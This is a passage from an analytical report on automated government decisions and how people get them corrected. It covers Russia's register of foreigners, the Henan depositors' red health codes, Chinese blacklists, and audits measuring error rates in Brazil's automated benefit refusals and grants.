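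RIA Novosti (2026) reports that Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Security Council, said in October 2026 that the register had proved effective. It also reports that he called the same day for better procedures for entering people in it and said it must not become an obstacle for law-abiding people. RT (2026) adds that he wanted to improve the procedures for removing them. Medvedev is not a critic of the register, so his remarks are good evidence that wrongful entries cause real trouble. The Interior Ministry does not appear to have published how many wrongful entries it has corrected, and public accounts of individual cases seldom include the documents needed to check them.

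A wrong entry can easily become correct before anyone reviews it. Suppose a builder from Uzbekistan pays the monthly tax that keeps his work permit valid, but the payment is filed under his old passport number. The software finds no payment under the new number and lists him as having no right to stay, so his bank blocks his account. If he then cannot pay the next month's tax, his permit will lapse, and the entry will be correct by the time an official reads his complaint. He should ask a relative to pay the tax on time while he disputes the entry.

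A foreigner can check the register on the Interior Ministry's website. An entry ends if the person leaves Russia or gains a legal basis to stay, but neither is a proper remedy for someone who had a legal basis all along, and leaving may bring a ban on returning. That person should apply to the ministry's migration department to correct the entry, attaching the permit, the registration slip and receipts that show the right passport number. The ministry has the usual seven working days to correct a proven error. If that fails, the person can turn to a prosecutor and the court, and again has to ask the judge for a suspension. Anyone facing deportation should ask for it at once, because the case is much harder to argue from abroad.

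The children on the list have the strongest claim to faster treatment. A Russian judge could order the authorities to restore a child's bank account or school place immediately, as the South African court did with children's identity numbers. However, the law gives children no general right to faster treatment.

### Red codes for bank depositors in Henan

In April 2022 several small rural banks in China's Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors from across the country planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, that June. Many found that their health codes had turned red.

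The health code was a phone app that classed people as green, yellow or red according to their supposed risk of spreading Covid-19. Guards at stations, shops and office buildings checked the colour, so someone with a red code could barely move around a city and might have to go into quarantine. Alibaba and Tencent helped local governments to design and run these systems, according to Wang.

Zhengzhou's discipline inspection commission, the Communist Party body that investigates misconduct by officials, later reported that officials in the city's Covid headquarters had arranged for 1,317 depositors to receive red codes. None of the depositors had been given a red code because of an infection risk. Of the 1,317, 446 had scanned a code on arriving in Zhengzhou, and the other 871 had not travelled there but had scanned a picture of a Zhengzhou code.

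Here officials themselves chose whom to restrict and used the software to hide their decision. A depositor who saw a red screen had no reason to think that anyone had chosen it, and the guard at the station could not tell a protester from a patient. The right to refuse a solely automated decision would not have helped the depositors, because the city could have truthfully replied that humans had decided.

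The depositors exposed it themselves by posting screenshots and comparing their movements. The pattern was obvious because people in different provinces had nothing in common except an account at the same banks. Chinese newspapers and well-known commentators covered the story. On 22 June, little more than a week after the first reports spread, the commission announced penalties for five people.

It found that two officials had made the decision without authority. One, a deputy head of the city party committee's political and legal affairs commission, which oversees the police and courts, lost his party and government posts. The other, the head of the city's Communist Youth League, received a serious party warning and a demotion. Three others who had helped carry out the decision received demerits. No public inquiry examined whether anyone more senior had known.

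The government justified the health code as a whole by saying that it let healthy people travel while the state contained infections. In 2020 this was a reasonable alternative to confining everyone. That reasoning could not justify using the code to stop bank customers, and the commission did not try to defend that use.

No court ruled on the red codes, probably for several reasons. The codes soon went back to green, so the depositors, who cared far more about their savings, had little left to gain from an order. To prove who had changed a code, they would have needed records that the city held. A judge in Zhengzhou would also have been ruling on people close to the party body that oversees the courts. The law did not strictly prevent a claim, since Chinese courts can declare an administrative act unlawful even after the authority has reversed it.

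### Correction through publicity and party discipline

The Henan case is the clearest example in China of publicity correcting an error. When online complaints embarrass higher officials, those officials send in the party's investigators, who can question staff and obtain internal records without a court order. This worked faster for the depositors than any appeal described so far. The investigators also established facts that the depositors could hardly have obtained themselves, such as the exact number of people affected.

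But nobody has a right to this kind of help. A discipline commission decides whether to investigate, and it is more likely to act for 1,317 angry savers than for one person whose code turned red on the day of a job interview. Censors can also remove the posts that the process depends on. The foreign workers and conscripts in the Russian registers have even less chance, because few people with influence would take up their cause.

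Party discipline also deals with the official rather than the victim. The commission's announcement gave the depositors no compensation for lost wages or hotel bills, no individual findings they could use in a later dispute, and no role in the proceedings. It set no rule on who may change a person's status in such a system or what record they must leave. A court judgment might have done some of this, although a local judgment would not have bound courts elsewhere.

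The penalties did not return anyone's savings. Depositors protested in Zhengzhou again on 10 July, and men in plain clothes beat some of them while breaking up the crowd. The depositors suffered much more this time, but publicity again led the authorities to act. The next day, the authorities announced that they would begin repaying customers, starting with those who had up to 50,000 yuan in the banks.

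### Removing a name from a Chinese blacklist

China has a more regular procedure for getting off a blacklist, which depends on who made the entry. Courts run the best-known list, which covers people who can pay a judgment debt but refuse to. Agencies run others for serious violations in fields such as food safety and tax. The press usually calls all these lists "social credit", although no single national score determines whether a person may board a train.

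A person on the court list cannot buy plane tickets or seats on most high-speed trains, stay in expensive hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. The Supreme People's Court justifies the list as a way to stop debtors from hiding their money while the people who won cases against them go unpaid. This is a strong argument, because a judgment is worth little if the loser can ignore it. The argument applies only to debtors who could pay, and the court's rules accordingly exclude those who cannot. The rules also forbid courts to list minors, a protection that Russia's register of controlled persons lacks.

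The person applies in writing to the court enforcing the debt. They can argue that they should never have been listed, that the details are wrong, or that the court should have deleted the entry, for example because they have paid. The court has 15 days to examine the application and, if it agrees, three working days to correct the list. If it rejects the application, the person has ten days to ask the next higher court to reconsider, and that court has another 15 days.

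Suppose Zhao paid his debt in full in May, but the receipt never reached the enforcement judge. He applies on 1 June, and the court rejects his application on 16 June. If he takes all ten days to prepare his request to the higher court, it may not answer until 11 July. The listing remains in force throughout, so he could be limited to slow trains for another 40 days despite having paid. He should file the bank record and the creditor's written confirmation with the first application. He cannot bring an ordinary lawsuit against the government, because the listing is a court's enforcement measure, not an administrative act.

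Putting someone on an agency's blacklist is an administrative act, so that person can apply for reconsideration and then go to court, as with a traffic fine. The market regulator, for example, must tell people the facts and grounds before it lists them and hear their response. A trader who never received that notice has a good argument for removal, even if the underlying accusation has some basis.

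Chinese agencies also offer "credit repair", which lets people who broke a rule and put the matter right apply to have the entry removed early. It is easy to confuse with correcting a mistake. The market regulator generally lists someone for three years and accepts an application for early removal after one year. A trader whom an official confused with a namesake is better off objecting that the entry is false and asking for immediate deletion, because applying for repair may involve a promise not to offend again, which looks like an admission.

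Even after the name is deleted, it may remain in copies that other agencies and private credit websites took earlier. Agencies still share data poorly despite a 2016 central government order that Wang cites, so some may not learn of the deletion. The person should ask the listing body for a dated decision, send it to every office and website that still displays the entry, and try to buy a train ticket before the day they need to travel.

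## Auditing a system and measuring its errors

Zhao can get his name removed from a Chinese blacklist, but that does not show how many other people are still on it after paying their debts. Judges and appeal boards hear only from people who complain. An auditor can also examine decisions nobody contested and estimate how often the system gets them wrong.

Of the five states, Brazil has the fullest record of auditing automated decisions and measuring their errors. CGU's *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023) examined how automation had changed refusals at INSS. The audit court, TCU, then checked samples of refused claims, and INSS's internal auditors did the same for a later period. In 2026 TCU examined the claims that software had granted.

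| Audit | Decisions examined | What the auditors looked for | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGU, October 2023 | All decisions on five benefits, 2021 and 2022 | Refusals, their grounds and the appeals against them | Refusals rose from 41% to 65% of automatic decisions |
| TCU, 2025 | Samples of automatic refusals (January to May 2024) and manual ones (2023) | Faulty refusals | 10.94% of automatic and 13.20% of manual refusals |
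| INSS internal audit, January 2026 | 261 automatic refusals, January to June 2025 | Refusals that depended on inconsistent answers | 110 of 261 |
| TCU, June 2026 | The system that grants benefits automatically | Whether people get the full amount | Some may get too little without knowing it |

A full audit has seven steps. The auditors define the set of decisions, draw a sample, decide each sampled case again by hand, classify the errors, report them as a share of the right total, issue orders, and check later what changed. The Brazilian auditors had problems with most of these steps.

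### Which decisions to examine

Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General (CGU) began with complete counts, which showed that software refused 204,275 claims in 2021 and 869,558 in 2022. The share of claims that officials refused fell from 53% to 50% over the same period, so CGU thought that software might have refused claims that officials would otherwise have refused.

Across both groups, INSS refused 51.6% of claims in 2021 and 54.5% in 2022. At the 2021 rate, it would have refused about 156,000 fewer claims in 2022. INSS may therefore have become stricter, but most of the 665,000 extra automatic refusals occurred because software handled a larger share of claims and the number of claims grew.

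The grounds for refusal are more informative than the totals. In August 2022, software began refusing maternity pay under a new rule to women who answered "no" when the form asked whether they had stopped working. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and software made 51,883 of them. Officials had refused fewer than 1,000 women a month on this ground, while software refused more than 10,000 a month. The question probably caused the increase, since mothers did not suddenly start working through their leave that August.

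In 2022 software also refused 120,220 claims for the assistance benefit for poor disabled people because a record suggested that the claimant had a job. Many of these people had only declared some paid work in the national welfare register. On 30 December the government barred INSS from refusing anyone for that declaration alone, and in January software refused 28 people on this ground. The new rule did not help those already refused.

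TCU and the internal auditors both left assistance benefits out of their samples. Anota Manaus reports that TCU cited a lack of staff and time. The best-known Brazilian error rates therefore do not cover the benefit for disabled people, which accounted for 454,266 automatic refusals in 2022, or 52% of the total in CGU's figures. Many of these refusals followed a medical or social assessment, so software did not always make the real decision.

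### The margin of error on 110 of 261

The internal auditors found that inconsistent answers on the form had decided 110 of 261 refusals, or 42.1%. If they had drawn these files at random from the 280,231 automatic refusals of that half-year, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level would be:

1.96 × √(0.421 × 0.579 ÷ 261) ≈ 0.06, or six percentage points

The true share would then probably lie between 36% and 48%, or about 101,000 to 135,000 refusals. The sample contains fewer than one in a thousand of the refusals, but this has little effect on the margin of error, which depends almost entirely on the number of files sampled. To halve that margin to three percentage points, the auditors would have needed four times as many files, or 1,044.

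The formula accounts only for random sampling error, and INSS does not state that the auditors chose the files at random. They also took similar numbers of files from benefit categories that may differ greatly in size: 60 survivors' pensions, 60 old-age pensions, 56 benefits for prisoners' families, 50 maternity claims and 35 contribution-based pensions.

This can distort the total. Answers conflicted with other evidence in 37 of the 60 survivors' claims but only 9 of the 60 old-age claims. Together, that makes 46 of 120, or 38%. But if old-age pensions made up 90% of the actual refusals for these two benefits, the correct estimate would be about 20%. Auditors who sample this way have to weight each benefit by its real number of refusals. Without these weights, the 42% figure describes only the 261 files and is a rough guide to the other 280,000.

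### Deciding each case again

The auditors next decide each sampled claim again from scratch. Ideally they do not know the original decision, since people tend to agree with one they have already seen. They also need the evidence that the software ignored, or they will confirm its refusals.

Their findings fall into more groups than "right" and "wrong". When the uninsured woman answered "no" to the maternity question, for example, the software reached the right result for the wrong reason. Nobody can know the right result for the farm worker with five unconfirmed years until that person has had a chance to send documents.

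It is also unclear whether some retirement claims should have been refused. The software refused them because the applicants supposedly received another benefit, although INSS had suspended or ended that benefit for fraud. The applicants' contribution records looked sufficient, but an official would have to check whether any of the recorded jobs were invented. Other errors favoured the applicant. In some rural claims, the software confirmed years of farm work because the person appeared in the register of fishermen.

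TCU separated clear faults from possible ones. It judged 10.94% of automatic refusals faulty and, according to Anota Manaus, found inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong refusal in another 28.64%. Together these make 39.6%, close to the internal auditors' 42%. The samples cover different periods, but the similarity suggests that the internal auditors counted both clear and possible faults. One in ten is therefore a better estimate of wrongful exclusion among these refusals than four in ten.

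Even one in ten may slightly overstate the share of refusals that were wrong, because a refusal can break a procedural rule and still reach the right result. Imenes (2025), writing in Correio da Manhã, quotes the TCU minister Aroldo Cedraz as calling the faults "desconformidades", or departures from the rules.

Auditors should publish how they classified each file, because totals can hide mistakes. The internal auditors counted 37 survivors' claims with contradictory answers, yet reported that such answers had decided 46. Even if every contradiction in the retirement claims was decisive, their figures for the five benefits add up to 105, not 110. They also gave 49 of 60 as 71.66%, when it is 81.67%. These errors don't overturn their main finding, but nobody outside INSS can tell which figures are correct.

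### Choosing the denominator

TCU's error rates were 10.94% for automatic refusals and 13.20% for manual ones. The combined rate must lie between the two, and would be about 12.5% if weighted by the numbers of automatic and manual refusals in 2022. Imenes instead added the two rates together and reported that 24.14% of refusals were wrong.

INSS replied to TCU that its supervision programme, Supertec, had reviewed almost 30,000 decisions in a year and upheld 91.8% of them. This more reassuring figure is compatible with TCU's finding, because the reviewed decisions seem to include grants as well as refusals. For example, if INSS decided 1,000 claims, refused 500 and made 82 mistakes, all of them refusals, 91.8% of its decisions would be right but 16.4% of its refusals would be wrong.

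Supertec's reviews were not very reliable either. In an earlier audit, TCU worked with INSS's internal auditors to examine how claims were supervised, because Supertec's own results had shown many departures from the rules. Imenes reports that supervisors wrongly confirmed or rejected the decision in 7.5% of a random sample. More than half of the staff who completed a claim in 2021 had none of their work reviewed.

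CGU's figures on appeals also need to be compared with the number of refusals. Automatic refusals accounted for 7% of appeals in 2021 and 25% in 2022, mainly because software was making far more refusals. People appealed against 5.3% of automatic refusals in 2021 and 5.8% in 2022, compared with 7.2% of manual refusals in 2022. Maternity pay is again an exception. Women appealed against 8.4% of the automatic refusals that depended on the question about stopping work, which is another sign that the question was faulty.

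Brazil's 10.94% can't be compared directly with the estimate that South Africa's SRD grant wrongly excluded 35% of eligible people, because the Brazilian figure is a share of refusals and the South African one is a share of eligible people. Two systems that treat eligible applicants identically can have different shares of wrongful refusals if they receive different numbers of ineligible applicants.

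| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Eligible applicants refused | 100 | 100 |
| Ineligible applicants, all refused | 400 | 1,900 |
| Share of eligible applicants refused | 10% | 10% |
| Share of refusals that are wrong | 20% | 5% |

System B looks four times better on Brazil's measure only because more ineligible people applied. By the South African estimate, almost all refusals at the time could have been wrong, which would put the rate on Brazil's measure close to 100%.

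Calculating the share of eligible Brazilian applicants who were wrongly refused requires the number of eligible applicants. In the first half of 2025, software refused 280,231 claims and granted 263,188. If TCU's error rate of 10.94% applied to these refusals and all the grants were right, the software refused about 30,700 of 293,800 eligible applicants, or 10.4%. With the 2022 totals, the same error rate gives 17.3%, because software then refused almost two claims for each one it granted. Both percentages are illustrations, since TCU's rate is from 2024 and covers fewer benefits. They also leave out eligible people who never applied.

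### Does software make fewer mistakes than officials?

TCU found an error rate 2.26 percentage points lower for software than for staff. This is plausible, since software applies a rule the same way all day and isn't influenced by a productivity bonus. In TCU's survey, 73% of INSS staff agreed that their workload made it hard to keep up with changes in the law. Some asked for help in a WhatsApp group because colleagues there answered faster than official support.

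But software and officials decide different claims. INSS automates the simpler ones, and TCU expects this to leave officials with more and more of the difficult ones. The next table uses invented numbers to show how much this difference can matter.

| | Refused by software | Wrong | Refused by officials | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 900 | 90 (10%) | 200 | 10 (5%) |
| Complicated claims | 100 | 20 (20%) | 800 | 120 (15%) |
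| All claims | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 1,000 | 130 (13%) |

Here officials are more accurate on both kinds of claim, yet their overall error rate is higher. The totals are close to TCU's real figures, so those figures cannot show which is more accurate.

The gap could also be due to chance. With 400 files in each sample, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.5 points, twice the gap that TCU found. Each sample would need about 1,600 files for a gap of this size to be unlikely to arise by chance. TCU also drew its sample of manual refusals from 2023 and its sample of automatic ones from 2024.

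To compare the software with officials fairly, INSS could have each decide the same random sample of new claims separately, then ask a third group to settle the disagreements. It would be cheaper to hold back one in every hundred automatic refusals and have an official decide the claim before the letter goes out. This would give INSS a continuous estimate of the software's errors, though not of the officials', and some wrongly refused people would get their benefit at once.

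The evidence on wrongful inclusion slightly favors software. CGU compared grants with death records and found 1,115 people who had apparently died before their benefit began. Software made 144 of these grants (12.9%), compared with 16.6% of all grants for the same benefits in 2021 and 2022. That is about two suspicious grants per 10,000 for software and just under three for officials, though software again had the easier claims.

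Software also repeats its mistakes, so a badly worded question can harm thousands of people in a month, although one change can stop the error everywhere. INSS already had a dashboard that would have shown the sudden rise in maternity refusals, but CGU found that only one employee looked at it regularly.

These figures suggest that automatic refusals are most dangerous where the software relies heavily on what people enter. Contradictory answers were four times as common in survivors' claims, which depend heavily on such entries, as in old-age claims, which depend more on registers. INSS therefore has good reason to stop software from refusing a claim based on an unchecked answer, though the figures do not justify a return to manual decisions for every claim.

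### Pensions that are too low

An audit of refusals misses people whose claims are approved but who receive too little. If a person's contribution record contains a doubtful period, such as a job that an employer reported late, the software leaves that period out and calculates the pension from the rest. In ruling 1498/2026, of 10 June 2026, TCU faulted INSS for not telling people about such problems, which they might have been able to correct. According to Grupo JML, TCU concluded that the system puts speed before the best benefit for the claimant.

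The internal auditors had already examined 60 retirement pensions that software granted. In 29 cases the pension was lower than the amount the app had shown the person when they applied, and in 11 the difference was more than R$500 a month. One person saw an estimate of R$5,776 and was granted R$2,539.

A pension lower than the estimate is not necessarily wrong, because the estimate counts every recorded period, including doubtful ones. Twenty people received more than their estimate. But some of the others could have used documents to resolve problems in their contribution records, for example with a period in elected office or a job that a labour court had recognised. INSS paid them the lower amount without first giving them that chance.

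The auditors also examined 1,294 requests to review automatic retirement pensions. In 89% of them, the person making the request thought the amount was wrong. This percentage is weak evidence about automatic pensions in general, since people who are happy with the amount rarely ask for a review. The first completed review that the auditors describe raised a pension from R$3,096 to R$3,333.

### Orders, deadlines and return visits

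Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) can give binding orders and fine officials who ignore them, while the Office of the Comptroller General (CGU) and the internal auditors can only recommend changes. In 2025 TCU gave the social security agency, INSS, 180 days to stop granting or refusing benefits without a record in its task-management system. Imenes reports that the deadline fell in September.

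The internal auditors found two maternity claims that show why this order matters. The software had closed both on 24 April 2025, but the service system contained no application for either, so nobody could tell who had applied, through which channel or with which documents. Although these cases predate the deadline, the auditors still recommended in January 2026 that INSS prevent such decisions, which suggests that it had not fully solved the problem.

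Successive audits have repeated other findings too. CGU warned in 2020 and again in 2023 that automatic grants could be too low. The internal auditors reached the same conclusion in January 2026, as did TCU in June. CGU also asked for better performance indicators in 2020. By 2023 INSS had introduced one of the five it planned, and in 2026 the internal auditors still found only one. It measures the share of claims that software decides, so it rises even when a question causes the software to wrongly refuse 50,000 women.

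Brazil's social security institute (INSS) changed a question in its maternity benefit application after the Comptroller General's office (CGU) criticised it. The old version asked about "afastamento", or leave from paid activity, which some women could take to mean leaving a job for good. The new one asks whether the person stopped working from the birth. The main risk remains, because answering "no" still leads to an instant refusal.

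Agencies sometimes dispute an auditor's findings. Brazil's social security agency, INSS, automatically closes claims for assistance benefits if the person has not sent requested documents within 35 days. The federal auditor, CGU, thought this conflicted with another INSS rule, which allows 75 days in some cases. INSS replied that the 35 days were the normal 30 plus five for the notice to arrive, and that the longer period applied only to a narrow group. It asked CGU to drop the recommendation, but in its final report CGU still asked INSS to re-examine the rules. A claimant who replied on day 50 would have to argue for the longer period before an appeal board or a judge.

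A staff shortage probably explains some of the slow progress. CGU found that only two of INSS's 19,510 employees worked directly on automatic decisions, or twelve including those with related tasks. Other INSS staff reported 348 possible faults in the first ten months of 2022. One person handled the reports, and CGU could not establish whether anyone had corrected the faults.

In March 2025 INSS announced a 90-day pilot programme, with a possible 90-day extension, to check automatic decisions, including refusals. The internal auditors had found no results from the pilot by the time they finished their tests.

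Their own report of January 2026 made 12 recommendations, which INSS accepted, and gave it 180 days to carry them all out. The first was to stop automatic grants until the person had been able to supply missing documents or choose to continue. In June, TCU found this problem unsolved and gave INSS another 180 days to pay the amount that is not in dispute and formally notify the person of anything that could increase it. That deadline falls on 7 December 2026 if counted from the day of the ruling. INSS does not appear to have announced that it has complied.

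To check compliance, TCU should draw a new random sample of grants with doubtful periods and count how many people received the notice. Even if all 60 people in a sample had received it, up to about 5% of the people outside it might not have.

### What auditors in the other states looked for

Wrongful payments are easier to find than wrongful refusals. An auditor can compare an entire payroll with a register of deaths without opening any case files. Brazil's federal audit court (TCU) checked every 2023 payroll of the social security institute (INSS) this way, looking for payments to dead people and for benefits that one person may not receive together. It also set out to estimate how often each check was right. Refused claimants do not appear in the payroll, so to detect a wrongful refusal, someone has to find the file and decide the case again.

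India's Comptroller and Auditor General examined UIDAI, which runs the Aadhaar identity system, in a report that reached Parliament in 2022. The auditors found that UIDAI had cancelled more than 475,000 Aadhaar numbers as duplicates by November 2019, less than 0.05% of the numbers issued. They also found that people had paid for most of the 30 million biometric updates in 2018–19, which were often needed because the original scans were poor.

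The report came close to examining wrongful exclusion when it criticised UIDAI for having no system to analyse why identity checks failed. But the auditors did not check whether people whose scans failed went home without food. The Jharkhand experiment is much better evidence of exclusion because it measured what households received. In a 2023 audit of the public health insurance scheme, the Comptroller found almost 750,000 beneficiaries registered under one obviously invented phone number. This is a good reason to distrust the data, but it does not show how many of these people were ineligible or how many eligible patients the scheme turned away.

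South Africa's Auditor-General checked the SRD grant while SASSA was still setting it up. In a September 2020 special report on Covid-19 spending, the office asked for further investigation of about 30,000 recipients who seemed to have other income. It found them by comparing databases, the same technique SASSA uses to refuse people, so some of the matches may have been out of date too.

The Auditor-General mainly looked for overpayments. The office does not appear to have reassessed a random sample of refused applications, although doing so could have replaced the disputed 35% estimate with a measured rate. It has a legal basis for addressing wrongful exclusion, because since 2019 it has been able to act on breaches of the law that cause substantial harm to the public, as well as on those that lose public money.

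In Russia, the Accounts Chamber audits federal spending and has criticised incomplete and unreliable data in the national register of social benefits. A missing payment record might let a family claim twice, and an outdated record might lead the Social Fund to refuse a family that qualifies. The Accounts Chamber does not appear to have published an error rate for refusals of the unified child benefit.

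China's National Audit Office also relies heavily on data matching. In 2015 it found that 3,119 people on the poverty register of Mashan county, in Guangxi, southern China, did not meet the criteria. Of these, 2,454 had bought cars, though matches with a vehicle register can be wrong there, as in Telangana. Local officials had drawn up the poverty register, so this was not an audit of automated decisions, but it shows what the auditors were looking for.

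The Mashan auditors also looked for exclusion and found about 600 households that the county had declared free of poverty to meet its annual target, although their incomes were still below the poverty line. Later national audits also counted people who qualified for assistance but did not receive it. These counts cover particular places and programmes, and the audit office does not appear to have used them to calculate an error rate for an automated benefit system.
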